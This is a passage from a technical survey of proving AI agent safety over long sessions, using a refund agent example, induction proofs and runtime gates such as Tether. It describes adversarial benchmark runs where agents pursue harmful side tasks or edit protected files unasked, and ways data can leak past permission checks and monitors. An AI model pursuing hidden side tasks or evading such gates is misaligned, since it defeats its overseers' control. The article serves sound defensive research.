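Reinhard and colleagues show that the same threshold works if the program also does things that don't depend on the array's size, such as adding each value to a running sum kept elsewhere. They derive their thresholds by simplifying a logical condition that implies safety. If this condition is stricter than the program needs, a threshold for the condition may not be a threshold for the program. Their programs also never allocate or free memory. The approach doesn't transfer easily to agents. For example, the refund agent with compaction changes its behaviour at step 60, so the calculation still depends on the length of the session.

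### Language models that decide from the current state alone

The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* finds every state an agent can reach when a particular language model chooses its actions. The user writes a model of the task, which gives the possible results of each action and their probabilities. The tool describes the starting state to the language model in a prompt, reads an action from the reply, and adds every state this action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. A program called Storm then calculates the exact probability of ever reaching a bad state.

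The verdict holds for runs of any length because every state on the finished map has a chosen action, and every possible result of that action is also on the map. Even a run of a million steps visits only states that the tool has already examined.

In one task, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell in with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.18 for a program trained on the task by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0, but it could not reach the goal either, because the goal is six moves from the start and the agent could reach only four states.

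These proofs depend on assumptions that a deployed agent usually breaks:

- *No memory.* An agent in a long session also uses its context, which changes at every step. The engineer could include the context in the state, but then states would almost never repeat. Compaction keeps the context below a fixed size and so makes the number of states finite, but it remains far too large to list.
- *Fixed seeds.* The tool asks the language model about each state once and assumes that the answer would always be the same. The researchers ensured this by fixing the random seeds. Deployed models often choose their words partly at random, so a single query could miss an action that the model takes one time in a hundred.
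- *A small state space.* The completed searches covered between 4 and 691 states, and each state requires a reply from the language model. The slowest one, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, took over four hours to cover 17 states of the ice task and exceeded the five-hour limit on a stock-trading task.

The refund model avoids all three problems, but it can't prove anything that depends on the language model choosing well.

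### No threshold for every agent

No method can compute a completeness threshold for every possible agent. This follows from a theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), a paper about *corrigible* agents, which accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly decide, for every pair of an agent and an environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever producing a forbidden action.

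The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose we had a perfect safety checker. Take any program *P* and build an agent that runs *P* internally, does nothing else while *P* is running, and takes a forbidden action if *P* stops. In an environment where nothing else happens, this agent is unsafe exactly when *P* stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether *P* stops. Since no program can do that for every *P*, the perfect checker can't exist.

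Each such agent has a smallest threshold, but for the same reason, no general method can compute it in every case. With such a method, we could compute the threshold for this agent, run the agent for that many steps, and see whether it had taken the forbidden action. If it hadn't, it never would, and we would know that *P* runs forever.

Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult the records of oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. The agents in this version can consult the same records, so they can still evade the checker. The result therefore has little bearing on using debate to oversee agents that lack this access.

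The theorem leaves open whether we can verify a particular agent. For instance, the refund agent without compaction is provably safe. The theorem also assumes that agents have unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory and therefore a finite number of states, but the resulting threshold may be too large to be useful, since a single kilobyte of notes can have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents.

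### Sampling and a probability of zero

Nayebi argues that limiting the number of steps makes the problem tractable, and claims that an efficient randomised procedure can decide, for any agent, whether the probability of a forbidden action within a chosen horizon is exactly zero. The procedure runs the agent repeatedly up to the horizon and records a 1 for each run in which the agent takes a forbidden action and a 0 otherwise. It adds random noise to each record to protect private data, averages the results, and classifies the agent as safe if the average is below 1/4.

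The proof guarantees only that the average is probably within 1/2 of the true rate, so this does not establish a probability of zero. An agent that misbehaves in 60 per cent of runs could average 0.2, which is within this tolerance, and pass. More runs would make the average more accurate, but an agent that misbehaves in one run in ten would then pass almost every time.

A stricter cut-off helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we drop the noise and declare an agent safe only if it never misbehaves in 10,000 runs. An agent that misbehaves once in a million runs still passes 99 per cent of the time. Whatever number of runs we choose, some agents misbehave too rarely for us to catch. The refund agent with compaction is one of them when its requests are random.

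No sampling method is likely to determine efficiently, for every agent, whether the probability of misbehaving is exactly zero. Suppose an agent sets each of the 100 true-or-false variables in a logical formula by tossing a coin, and misbehaves if the formula comes out true. Its probability of misbehaving is positive exactly when some setting of the variables makes the formula true, and is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if only one setting does. A procedure that could always tell this from zero would solve the satisfiability problem, which SAT solvers work on. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

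Sampling can efficiently distinguish agents that never misbehave from agents that misbehave in at least half of their runs. If the agent and environment have finitely many options at each step, a program can also check every combination of options to decide whether the probability of misbehavior within a fixed horizon is exactly zero. A bounded model checker does this more efficiently, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the horizon.

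### How multi-step guarantees weaken

Nayebi also proves guarantees for agents built to a particular design. The agent's reward has five parts: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, honesty, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights put the four safety parts ahead of the task. If the agent learns these rewards perfectly and plans perfectly, the theorem gives a failure probability of zero over any finite horizon. Otherwise, it gives this upper limit on the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible within *T* steps:

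Pr(failure within *T* steps) ≤ ε × *C* × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε measures the errors in learning and planning, and *C* depends on the weights and on γ. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future: a reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ times its full value. The sum in brackets shows how the limit grows with the horizon:

| Discount factor γ | 1 step | 10 steps | 60 steps | 500 steps |
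| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.5 | 82 | 15,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 17 | 5,000 | 7 × 10²³ |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10⁷⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁶⁴⁹ |

At γ = 0.99, keeping the limit at 1 per cent over 500 steps requires ε × *C* to be about 15,000 times smaller than for a single step. A limit above 1 is true of any agent, so it is uninformative. The limit grows so fast with the number of steps because later rewards are discounted. A failure at step 400 barely lowers the total reward as counted from the start, so a nearly optimal agent could still have a high chance of failing then. The real risk may be much lower than the limit.

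The theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain from later rewards. Nayebi concludes that suitable weights exist only if γ is below 1/3, or lower in some cases, but γ must in fact be below 1/9. The smallest safety margin is at most the smallest safety weight, *w*. The later rewards could differ by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, and this sum is more than 4*w*. The margin can therefore exceed that difference only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which gives the 1/9 limit. Only the last of the table's three rows meets this condition, and it describes an agent that hardly looks beyond its next step. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but applying the same cap at every step would shrink the safety margins too.

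The paper also bounds gradual loss of human control, which it measures on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the failures above occurs, the probability that the measure ever exceeds a level λ within *T* steps is at most exp(−λ²/(2*T*)). Even at the top of the scale, where λ = 1, the bound is 61 per cent for one step, 99.2 per cent for 60 steps and 99.9 per cent for 500, so it provides almost no assurance about a long session.

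Nayebi proposes ways to measure honesty and side effects that work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but acknowledges that extending them to agents that use tools for several hours would require richer data.

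## Proving safety for any length by induction

Proof by induction can establish that a system is safe in sessions of any length, without searching up to a completeness threshold. The engineer proves that every starting state is safe and that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state. The state after step 1 is then safe, so the state after step 2 is safe, and so on. A condition that passes both checks is called an *inductive invariant*.

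*Counterexample-Guided k-Induction for Fast Bug Detection* (Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, 2017) gives the example of a loop that adds 2 to a sum on each pass. The claim is that the sum always equals twice the number of passes. The loop may run up to 2³² − 1 times, so a bounded check would have to unroll it about four billion times. Induction needs only one pass, because if the sum is 2*i* after pass *i*, adding 2 makes it 2(*i* + 1) after the next.

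### The base case and the inductive step

Mary Sheeran and others proposed *k-induction* in 2000, which extends ordinary induction by assuming *k* safe states in a row instead of one. In *CIII*, Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) define it by two conditions. *I*, *T* and *P* again stand for the starting states, the steps and the safety property, and ⇒ means "implies".

Base case: I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ⇒ P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)

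Inductive step: P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⇒ P(sₖ)

The base case is a bounded check to *k* − 1 steps. The inductive step requires that *k* consecutive safe states can only lead to another safe state. This step leaves out *I*, so s₀ can be any state and the argument applies at step 500 as well as at step 5. Setting *k* to 1 gives ordinary induction. A larger *k* makes the inductive step easier to pass, because a counterexample needs a longer run of safe states before the violation, but each increase of 1 adds another copy of *T* to the formula.

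Without *I*, the solver may start from a state that no session can reach. Su and colleagues call a safe state with an unsafe successor a *counterexample to induction*. If the property is true, every such state is unreachable, because a session that reached it could move to the unsafe successor. But the failed check does not show whether the state is reachable, so the engineer learns only that this proof failed.

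*Beyond k-induction* (Gadelha, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that loops forever and goes wrong only if a variable *s* exceeds 5, which never happens in a real run. The inductive step can start with *s* at 6, so it keeps failing as *k* rises, and the tool eventually stops and returns "unknown".

A failed inductive step can still help find real errors. It produces a path that ends in a violation, so a search from the starting state only has to reach the beginning of that path. Gadelha and colleagues used this shortcut to find an error at a depth of 1,024 after 513 rounds of search.

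### The refund agent without compaction

Without compaction, the copy always equals the true total, but the solver is not given this fact, so the model keeps them as two separate variables. Both are non-negative whole numbers. The property is that the total is at most 500.

Ordinary induction fails because the solver can start from a state that no session can reach. In that state, the true total is 500 and the copy that the gate checks is 0, which satisfies the property. When the agent requests 10, the gate compares 0 + 10 with the limit and pays, which raises the true total to 510 and violates the property.

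Raising *k* does not help, because for any *k* the agent can start from the same state, request 0 for *k* − 1 steps and then request 10. The requests for 0 leave the state unchanged, so the solver still finds *k* safe states followed by an unsafe one.

The usual remedy is to require every state in the sequence to be different. This is sound because the shortest path to a violation never repeats a state. Every step must now include a payment of at least 1, so the sequence can't stay safe indefinitely. The longest counterexample starts with a total of 1 and a copy of 0, and the agent requests 1 each time. The sequence has 500 safe states, with totals from 1 to 500, before the total reaches 501. The inductive step therefore fails at *k* = 500 and succeeds at *k* = 501.

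This proof takes more work than necessary. Its base case is a bounded check to 500 steps, which is the recurrence diameter, so that check already proves the property without induction. If the shop raised the limit to 5 million, *k* would have to rise to 5,000,001.

The proof takes much less computation if we add the missing fact to the property, which becomes "the total is at most 500, and the copy equals the total." Both numbers start at 0, so the base case holds. For the inductive step, suppose both equal some number *t* of at most 500. If the gate pays *r*, then *t* + *r* is at most 500 and both numbers become *t* + *r*. If the gate refuses, neither changes. The stronger property therefore passes at *k* = 1, and the same argument works for a limit of any size. A copy that overstates the spending would also be safe, because "the total is at most the copy, and the copy is at most 500" is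 an inductive invariant too.

### Restoring compaction

Compaction breaks the condition that the copy equals the total. Suppose both are 500 and the last compaction was 59 steps ago. On the next step the total cannot rise, but the harness then resets the copy to 0, leaving a total of 500 and a copy of 0. This state made ordinary induction fail. It was unreachable without compaction, but the agent that always requests 10 now reaches it at step 60, one step before the violation.

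No other added condition can repair the proof, because any inductive invariant that implied the limit would prove that the total never exceeds 500, and the total can exceed 500. The engineer has to change the harness. If compaction carried the true total into the new copy, the two numbers would stay equal and the proof at *k* = 1 would work again.

### How solvers find stronger conditions

For the refund agent, an engineer can find the missing condition by reading the gate's rule. In larger systems, the missing condition can be very hard to find, so researchers have developed ways to search for it automatically.

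Kenneth McMillan introduced *interpolation* to model checking in 2003. Prince, Rahman and Sheerazuddin (2022), in *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction*, describe an implementation. The method works as follows:

1. Take the bounded formula for some depth *k* and split it in two. Part A contains the starting states and the first step. Part B contains the remaining steps and the violation.
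2. If the formula has no solution, use the solver's proof to compute an *interpolant*, a condition on the state after the first step. Every state that the system can reach in that step satisfies it. No state that satisfies it is unsafe or can lead to a violation in the remaining *k* − 1 steps.
3. Add all the states that satisfy the interpolant to the starting states, and repeat.
4. If an interpolant adds no new states, stop. No step leads out of the collected set, so membership of the set is an inductive invariant.
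5. If the solver finds a violation from the enlarged set, it may have started from an unreachable state. Raise *k* and begin again from the real starting states. A violation from those is genuine.

For the refund agent without compaction, a shallow search might produce the interpolant "the total is at most 10". This is true after one step but doesn't help prove safety, because the next rounds may give 20, then 30, and so on. At *k* = 51 the solver can no longer return this interpolant, since an agent with a total of 10 and a copy of 0 could reach a total of 510 in the remaining 50 steps. The interpolant must now also restrict the copy, for example by requiring that "the copy equals the total, and both are at most 500". Prince and colleagues note that the method generally finishes before *k* reaches the diameter.

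*IC3*, also called *property-directed reachability*, avoids long formulas by working one step at a time. It keeps a series of sets called *frames*. Frame *i* contains every state that the system can reach within *i* steps, and usually some that it can't. The algorithm repeats two operations, which Su and colleagues call blocking and propagation:

- *Blocking.* IC3 looks in the latest frame for a state that breaks the property or can lead to a violation. It then checks whether any state in the previous frame leads there. If none does, it removes the state, along with as many similar states as the same argument covers. If some state does, IC3 tries to remove that one first, working backwards. A chain that gets back to a starting state is a real violation.
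- *Propagation.* IC3 takes each restriction it has learned about one frame and checks whether it also holds one step later. If so, it adds the restriction to the next frame. When two neighbouring frames become equal, that set is an inductive invariant and the proof is complete.

In the refund model without compaction, IC3 can immediately rule out the state with a total of 500 and a copy of 0, because that state is not a starting state and can only be reached from itself, by an idle step.

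The method needs an invariant that can be described briefly. IC3 normally builds it from *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of several bits to have a given value. "The copy equals the total" takes only 18 clauses for nine-bit numbers, two for each bit. But Su and colleagues describe a small circuit whose proof needs the fact that *r*₁ + *r*₂ = *r*₃ + *r*₄. An engineer can write this equation in one line, though the number of clauses needed to express it grows exponentially with the number of bits. At the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition, there were 46 problems that no tool solved.

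### Proofs about neural controllers

Researchers have used these methods on small neural networks that control machines or computer systems. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applied k-induction to Aurora, a network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Aurora has 30 inputs, which are three statistics for each of its last ten changes of speed. It has one hidden layer of 48 neurons and one output, which determines whether the computer speeds up or slows down its sending.

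Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties for runs of any length: Aurora eventually speeds up if network conditions stay excellent, and eventually slows down if they stay poor. For each property, the solver looked for *k* consecutive decisions, starting anywhere, that all failed to make the desired change. The first proof succeeded at *k* = 2 within seconds and the second at *k* = 5 after about four and a half hours. The desired change therefore comes at least once in every two decisions under excellent conditions and every five under poor ones, which is a stronger result than "eventually". Unreachable starting states were not a problem because the model allows Aurora to start in any state.

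The second proof took so much longer partly because each extra step requires another copy of the network, which can make the running time grow exponentially. Amir and colleagues reduced the work by requiring successive inputs to overlap, as they do in real use. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a later tool that also unrolls the network to check both parts of k-induction.

Amir and colleagues also studied Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video from 25 inputs. They proved at *k* = 1 that it never ranks the highest resolution first when downloads are slow. The proof took about 20 minutes and assumed that each four-second piece of video takes 4 to 15 seconds to download. They also proved, without k-induction, that DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs, has a fault: when all the jobs in the queue are identical, the network always ranks starting the second job above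 waiting, even when no resources are free.

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, proved safety properties for controllers with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons each. Their program calculates a set that includes every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. It stops when a new set lies within the earlier ones. If none of the sets contains a bad state, the controller is safe for any number of steps.

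The shape of these sets matters a great deal. In one task, a controller has to keep a car from hitting the car in front. Rectangles were too coarse and included crashes that could not happen. Octagons represented the distance between the cars precisely enough to exclude crashes, but they also included each car's position on the road. That position keeps growing, so the sets never stopped changing. Bacci and colleagues solved this with a hand-designed shape that includes the distance but not the absolute position.

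They gave the program five minutes per controller:

| Task | Conditions | Controllers proved safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a ball bouncing | Standard | 11 of 11 |
| Avoid the car in front | Exact sensors | 20 of 22 |
| Avoid the car in front | Sensor errors up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0.001 seconds per step | 4 of 6 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0.02 seconds per step | 3 of 6 |

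The remaining controllers may also be safe. When the calculated sets include a bad state, the controller may not actually be able to reach it, so the result is inconclusive. The fall from 20 to 5 with noisy sensors may therefore reflect less safe controllers, less precise sets, or both.

Many newer tools still check a fixed number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, includes a time horizon in its definition of a system controlled by a neural network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, explains that this is common because small errors in the calculated sets add up from step to step until the sets are too large to prove anything.

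Researchers avoid this build-up by proving that a single step preserves a condition. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE, which takes control rules already proved safe for unlimited time and turns them into a requirement on the network's individual decisions. Any network that meets the requirement has the same guarantee, as tests on avoiding aircraft collisions demonstrated. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead describes a method that leaves the network unproved and, at run time, replaces any action that would break a proven invariant.

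A *barrier certificate* expresses an inductive invariant as a numerical function. The function must be at least 0 in every starting state and below 0 in every bad state, and the engineer must prove that no step takes it from 0 or above to below 0. A *control barrier function* requires only that some available action keeps its value at 0 or above, so the controller must choose such an action. The function can be a neural network, which lets it describe complicated safe regions. According to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), the main obstacles to checking such a function are the network's size and the number of variables in the system. The paper reports checking larger networks than the leading SMT-based methods could.

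Its method calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output over a whole region of states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on a tool that also uses such limits and divides a region into smaller pieces when the limits are too loose to settle the question. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, study the related problem of finding every state from which some sequence of actions can keep the system safe forever. They calculate one set inside the true set and one that contains it. The neural network in their systems is part of the model of the machine, not the controller, so their results do not establish that a learned controller chooses well.

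### Limiting the probability of ever failing

Induction has a counterpart for systems with a small chance of failure that no proof can remove. The engineer assigns each state a nonnegative number *V* that is at least 1 in every failed state. If, from every state that has not failed, the expected value of *V* after the next step is no higher than its current value, then the probability that the system ever fails is at most *V*(s₀), the value at the start.

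We can see why by imagining a very large number of sessions, each frozen at its first failure. The average of *V* never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most *V*(s₀). Since *V* is at least 1 in every failed session and at least 0 in the others, the fraction of failed sessions is also at most *V*(s₀), however long the sessions run. Mathematicians call *V* a *supermartingale* and this bound Ville's inequality.

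For example, suppose the shop has a refund reserve of 10 units. At each step the reserve rises by 1 with probability 2/3 and falls by 1 with probability 1/3, and the shop fails if the reserve reaches 0. Let *V* be ½ raised to the power of the reserve. A rise halves *V* and a fall doubles it, so the expected value of *V* after a step equals its present value, because 2/3 × ½ + 1/3 × 2 = 1. *V* starts at 1/1,024 and equals 1 when the reserve is empty, so the probability of ever running out is at most 1/1,024.

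This works because the reserve tends to grow, which makes failure less and less likely. If every step carried the same small chance of failure, an endless session would be certain to fail, and *V* could not start below 1. For such systems, the engineer can let the expected value of *V* rise by up to a small amount δ at each step. The probability of failure within *T* steps is then at most *V*(s₀) + δ*T*. With *V*(s₀) = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, this bound is 0.6 per cent for 500 steps and 5.1 per cent for 5,000.

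Engineers also call a function of this kind a *stochastic barrier function*. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* notes that Mathiesen and others verified such functions in 2023 by the same technique of calculating output limits. The proof needs the probability of each possible outcome at each step, or at least reliable limits on those probabilities. An engineer may have these for sensor noise, but nobody has them for a language model's choice of action in every possible context.

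### Language models that propose invariants

Language models can help with the difficult part of an induction proof by suggesting the missing condition. A solver then checks the suggestion, so a wrong one wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

Su and colleagues tested this on three open-source processor designs. Of 222 checks of whether the processors follow their specification, existing tools proved 146 within five hours. For each of the other 76, GPT-5.2 read the design and a counterexample to induction, then proposed conditions that would exclude the counterexample. Su and colleagues used a short bounded check to filter out wrong proposals, then ran IC3 and k-induction to try to complete the proof. They did not let the model change the design or add assumptions, because either would have made the proof easier without making the processor correct.

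The system proved 43 of the 76 checks, though one proof finished after the time limit. The 43 included all the remaining checks of two processors, in which real multiplication and division were replaced with simpler operations. All 33 checks of the third processor failed. That processor handles numbers roughly one bit at a time, so a single instruction takes many cycles, and the shortest counterexample to a wrong proposal can be nearly 100 cycles long. The bounded check was limited to 15 seconds and often did not reach that many cycles, so wrong proposals passed the filter.

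In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026) had six language models propose conditions for 109 hardware-verification tasks. When the models could revise their proposals after feedback from the solver, at least one succeeded on 98 tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 94. Some tasks had served as worked examples in the prompts or were close variants of those examples. Without these tasks, the success rate over all set-ups was 84 per cent.

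The results also show how much more an inductive proof demands than a bounded check. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed 6,251 conditions, of which 5,025 held in every run of up to 30 steps. Only 2,093 of those were inductive on their own. Some of the other 2,932 may fail in longer runs, while others may be true but need a further condition to prove them.

Peled and colleagues compared their system with three established tools on 31 tasks that at least one of those tools had failed to prove within ten minutes. Given an hour per task, their system solved 27, while the other tools solved 25, 13 and 13. The comparison is biased toward the new system, because its score combines the best results of six models and the selection left out tasks that all three tools had proved within ten minutes. At least one of the three tools solved every task but one, which the new system solved in 29 seconds.

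The same approach could work for an agent's harness, which is ordinary software. A language model reading the refund gate's code might well propose the condition that the copy must equal the total, and a solver would then find that compaction breaks it.

### Why induction does not yet work on a large language model

An induction proof about the language model itself would need a usable formula for *T*. Aurora has about 1,500 weights, and checking five copies of it took hours. A large language model has many billions of weights and runs once for every token it writes, so a single step of 300 tokens would require about 300 copies. *T* would also have to cover everything that a website, a program or a person might send back.

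The proof would also need an invariant that describes which internal states are safe. Amir and colleagues chose their systems partly because each input has a clear meaning, such as a delay or a download time, so an engineer can write "network conditions are excellent" as a range of numbers. Nobody knows how to write "the agent still intends to respect the user's limits" as a condition on a language model's context or the activity of its neurons. An invariant that allowed every possible context would not need such a condition, but the property would then probably be false, because some text is likely to provoke the forbidden action.

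Increasing *k* is unlikely to help, for the same reason as in the refund example. An agent can reread a file any number of times and then do something harmful, so a long run of safe steps need not imply that the next one is safe. Forbidding repeated states ruled out the idle steps in the refund model, but it doesn't here, because each reading adds to the agent's context and so creates a new state.

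## Guarantees placed in the software around the model

An engineer who cannot write a formula for how a language model chooses its actions can assume it might choose any action and prove properties of the gate instead. If the gate admits only safe actions, the session stays safe whatever the model outputs.

A refused action leaves the state unchanged, so the induction proof only has to show that every action the gate admits in a safe state leads to another safe state. A bad summary, a hostile email or a newer language model can change what the agent requests, but the proof covers every possible request.

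This works only if every action passes through the gate and the agent cannot alter the gate or the data it relies on. The rule must also concern something the gate can observe. In the refund example, the gate relied on a number in the agent's own context, and compaction erased it.

### Keeping the refund total inside the gate

Suppose the gate keeps its own running total of the agent's payments, in storage that the agent cannot write to and compaction does not alter. The gate admits a request to pay *r* only if the total plus *r* is at most 500, and it adds each payment to the total.

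The condition "the record equals the true total, and both are at most 500" is now an inductive invariant. The proof is the same as for the agent without compaction, because compaction changes the agent's context but neither number. The agent that always requests 10 reaches 500 at step 50, and the gate refuses every request from step 51 on, including the one at step 61, just after the compaction. After a compaction, the agent's context may no longer show that the money has run out, so the agent may waste steps on requests that the gate will refuse, but it cannot exceed the limit.

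An engineer could instead make compaction carry the true total into the new summary. The proof would then depend on the summarising code copying it correctly every time, and compaction often drops what users have told an agent. Storing the total where compaction cannot change it is safer.

Two details of the gate can still break the proof. If the harness crashes after making a payment but before recording it, the record is too low. Recording the payment first avoids this, because a crash can then only make the record too high. The second problem arises when two agents share the gate. If the record is 495 and the gate checks two requests for 5 before updating it, both pass and the total reaches 505. The gate must therefore check and record one request before checking the next.

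The invariant also covers only the total. An agent that pays all 500 to the wrong customers never violates it.

### Rules that ignore earlier steps

The simplest gates apply the same test to every action, regardless of what came before. Metere proposes one for agent *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Each skill has a manifest that lists its capabilities, such as reading files in one folder. A single function, the dispatcher, passes tool calls to the outside world and accepts only those whose capability is on the list.

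In *typed dispatch*, this condition is part of the dispatcher's type, which describes the inputs it permits and is checked by a compiler. The compiler rejects the harness if any part of it could pass the dispatcher a call that might not meet the condition. The guarantee holds at step 500 as it does at step 1, because the test uses only the current call and a fixed list. This is true only if the agent can reach the outside world solely through the dispatcher. A script that the agent starts through a permitted call might also do more than the call declares, so Metere analyzes the scripts separately.

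*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to servers that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to software. It runs each server in an environment that enforces the server's manifest, and this enforcement added 0.6 milliseconds on average. A program can write most of the manifests. Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of them to the servers' developers, and according to those who replied, 80.9 per cent needed no correction.

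Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that permissions of this kind cannot prevent misuse that stays within them. An agent that may read a customer file and contact a website can leak the file without exceeding its permissions. The gate can block the leak only if it keeps a record that the agent has read the file.

### Tether: a gate that tracks where data has gone

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that runtime monitors guarantee safety only for single steps or short horizons. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, a gate for coding agents whose guarantees hold for sessions of any length.

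The text of a shell command often does not reveal what the command will do, so Tether runs each of a coding agent's commands in a disposable sandbox. File changes go into a temporary layer, and a proxy holds back network requests. Tether records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

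The gate keeps a security label for every file and network address, and one for the agent's context. Confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A second scale separates trusted data from untrusted data. Each permitted action updates the labels by a fixed rule:

| Action | Change to the labels |
| --- | --- |
| The agent reads a file | The context's label rises to at least the file's label |
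| The agent writes to a file | The file's label rises to at least the context's label |
| A command copies one file to another | The destination takes the source's label, or a higher one if its folder requires it |
| The agent deletes a file | The file's label returns to the lowest level |
| A command uploads a file | None |

A refused action changes no labels. Copying a file does not raise the context's label, because the contents never reach the agent.

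Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a company's inventory, which is Sensitive, and a status report, which is Public. In this simplified policy, only Public files may go to an outside website.

| Step | Command | Report's label beforehand | Verdict | Report's label afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allowed | Public |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allowed | Sensitive |
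| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Refused | Sensitive |

Steps 1 and 3 run the same command, so a gate that checked each command separately would have to treat them the same way. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, the label carries over with each copy, and the gate still blocks the upload. The agent can still copy a public template and upload the copy.

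The gate would also refuse the third step if it came 500 steps after the second, or after several compactions. Not every gate with a memory can do this. Dogwood, a tool from Amazon Web Services, keeps a log of past tool calls instead of labels. According to Sistla and colleagues, its rules look back at most 24 hours by default, so it would allow an upload two days after the copy. Each rule also describes a fixed number of copies. With four kinds of copying action, an engineer would need 1,364 patterns to cover every chain of up to five copies, and a chain of six would still pass. A simpler rule can block every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it also blocks harmless ones.

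### Proofs over sessions of any length

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The proofs and the running gate use the same definitions, so nobody has to translate the policy between them. They proved seven invariants for a policy of 24 rules. A language model writes each candidate proof and Lean checks it.

One invariant is that an agent whose context starts at Sensitive or below never gets Secret data in its context. Part of the proof is short enough to follow by hand. It shows that the context's label never rises above Sensitive:

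1. At the start, the label is at most Sensitive by assumption.
2. Only two kinds of action can raise it, reading a file and receiving data from a network address. The policy permits either only if the source's label is at most Sensitive.
3. The new label is the higher of the old label and the source's label. Both are at most Sensitive, so the new one is too.
4. The other nine kinds of action leave the context's label alone.

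By induction, the label stays at or below Sensitive through any number of actions. The full proof also has to show that labels stay correct as data moves, so that Secret data cannot end up in a file with a lower label. Two of the other invariants are that Secret data never leaves the local network and that an agent that has seen untrusted or sensitive data cannot raise its own privileges.

Labels can only be combined by taking the higher one, so they cannot be used to add up payments. Sistla and colleagues leave counts and rate limits to future work, so Tether could not yet enforce the refund limit.

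None of the eleven actions lowers the context's label, so once the agent has read one Sensitive file, the benchmark policy blocks every upload to an outside website for the rest of the session. Compaction should not lower the label, because the summary may repeat what the file said. An agent running for 500 steps is more likely to have read such a file than one running for 20, so it will probably have more uploads blocked, which may become a nuisance.

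### How well Tether worked

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded coding-agent runs from two benchmarks. In the adversarial runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its assigned work, while in the benign runs it did only the assigned work.

| Benchmark | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs blocked by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
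| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

For comparison, they ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each proposed command. It caught 91.6 per cent of the adversarial runs and blocked 9.7 per cent of the benign ones. When they gave it Tether's policy, it blocked 3.5 per cent of the benign runs, fewer than Tether did, but caught only 89.2 per cent of the adversarial ones.

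Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from agents editing protected files without being asked to, which some users would want a gate to stop. Another 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files along with all the others. Tether cannot detect whether the agent used the secret files.

The 100 per cent figure applies only to runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether models. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs that they could not replay in full and runs in which the harm lay in the content of a permitted change, such as bad code in a file the agent was supposed to edit. They put these last at 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena. Another 36.3 and 71.5 per cent, respectively, used background processes or databases, which Tether can block entirely but cannot follow data through. The paper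 does not make clear what totals these percentages refer to, but the excluded share was evidently large.

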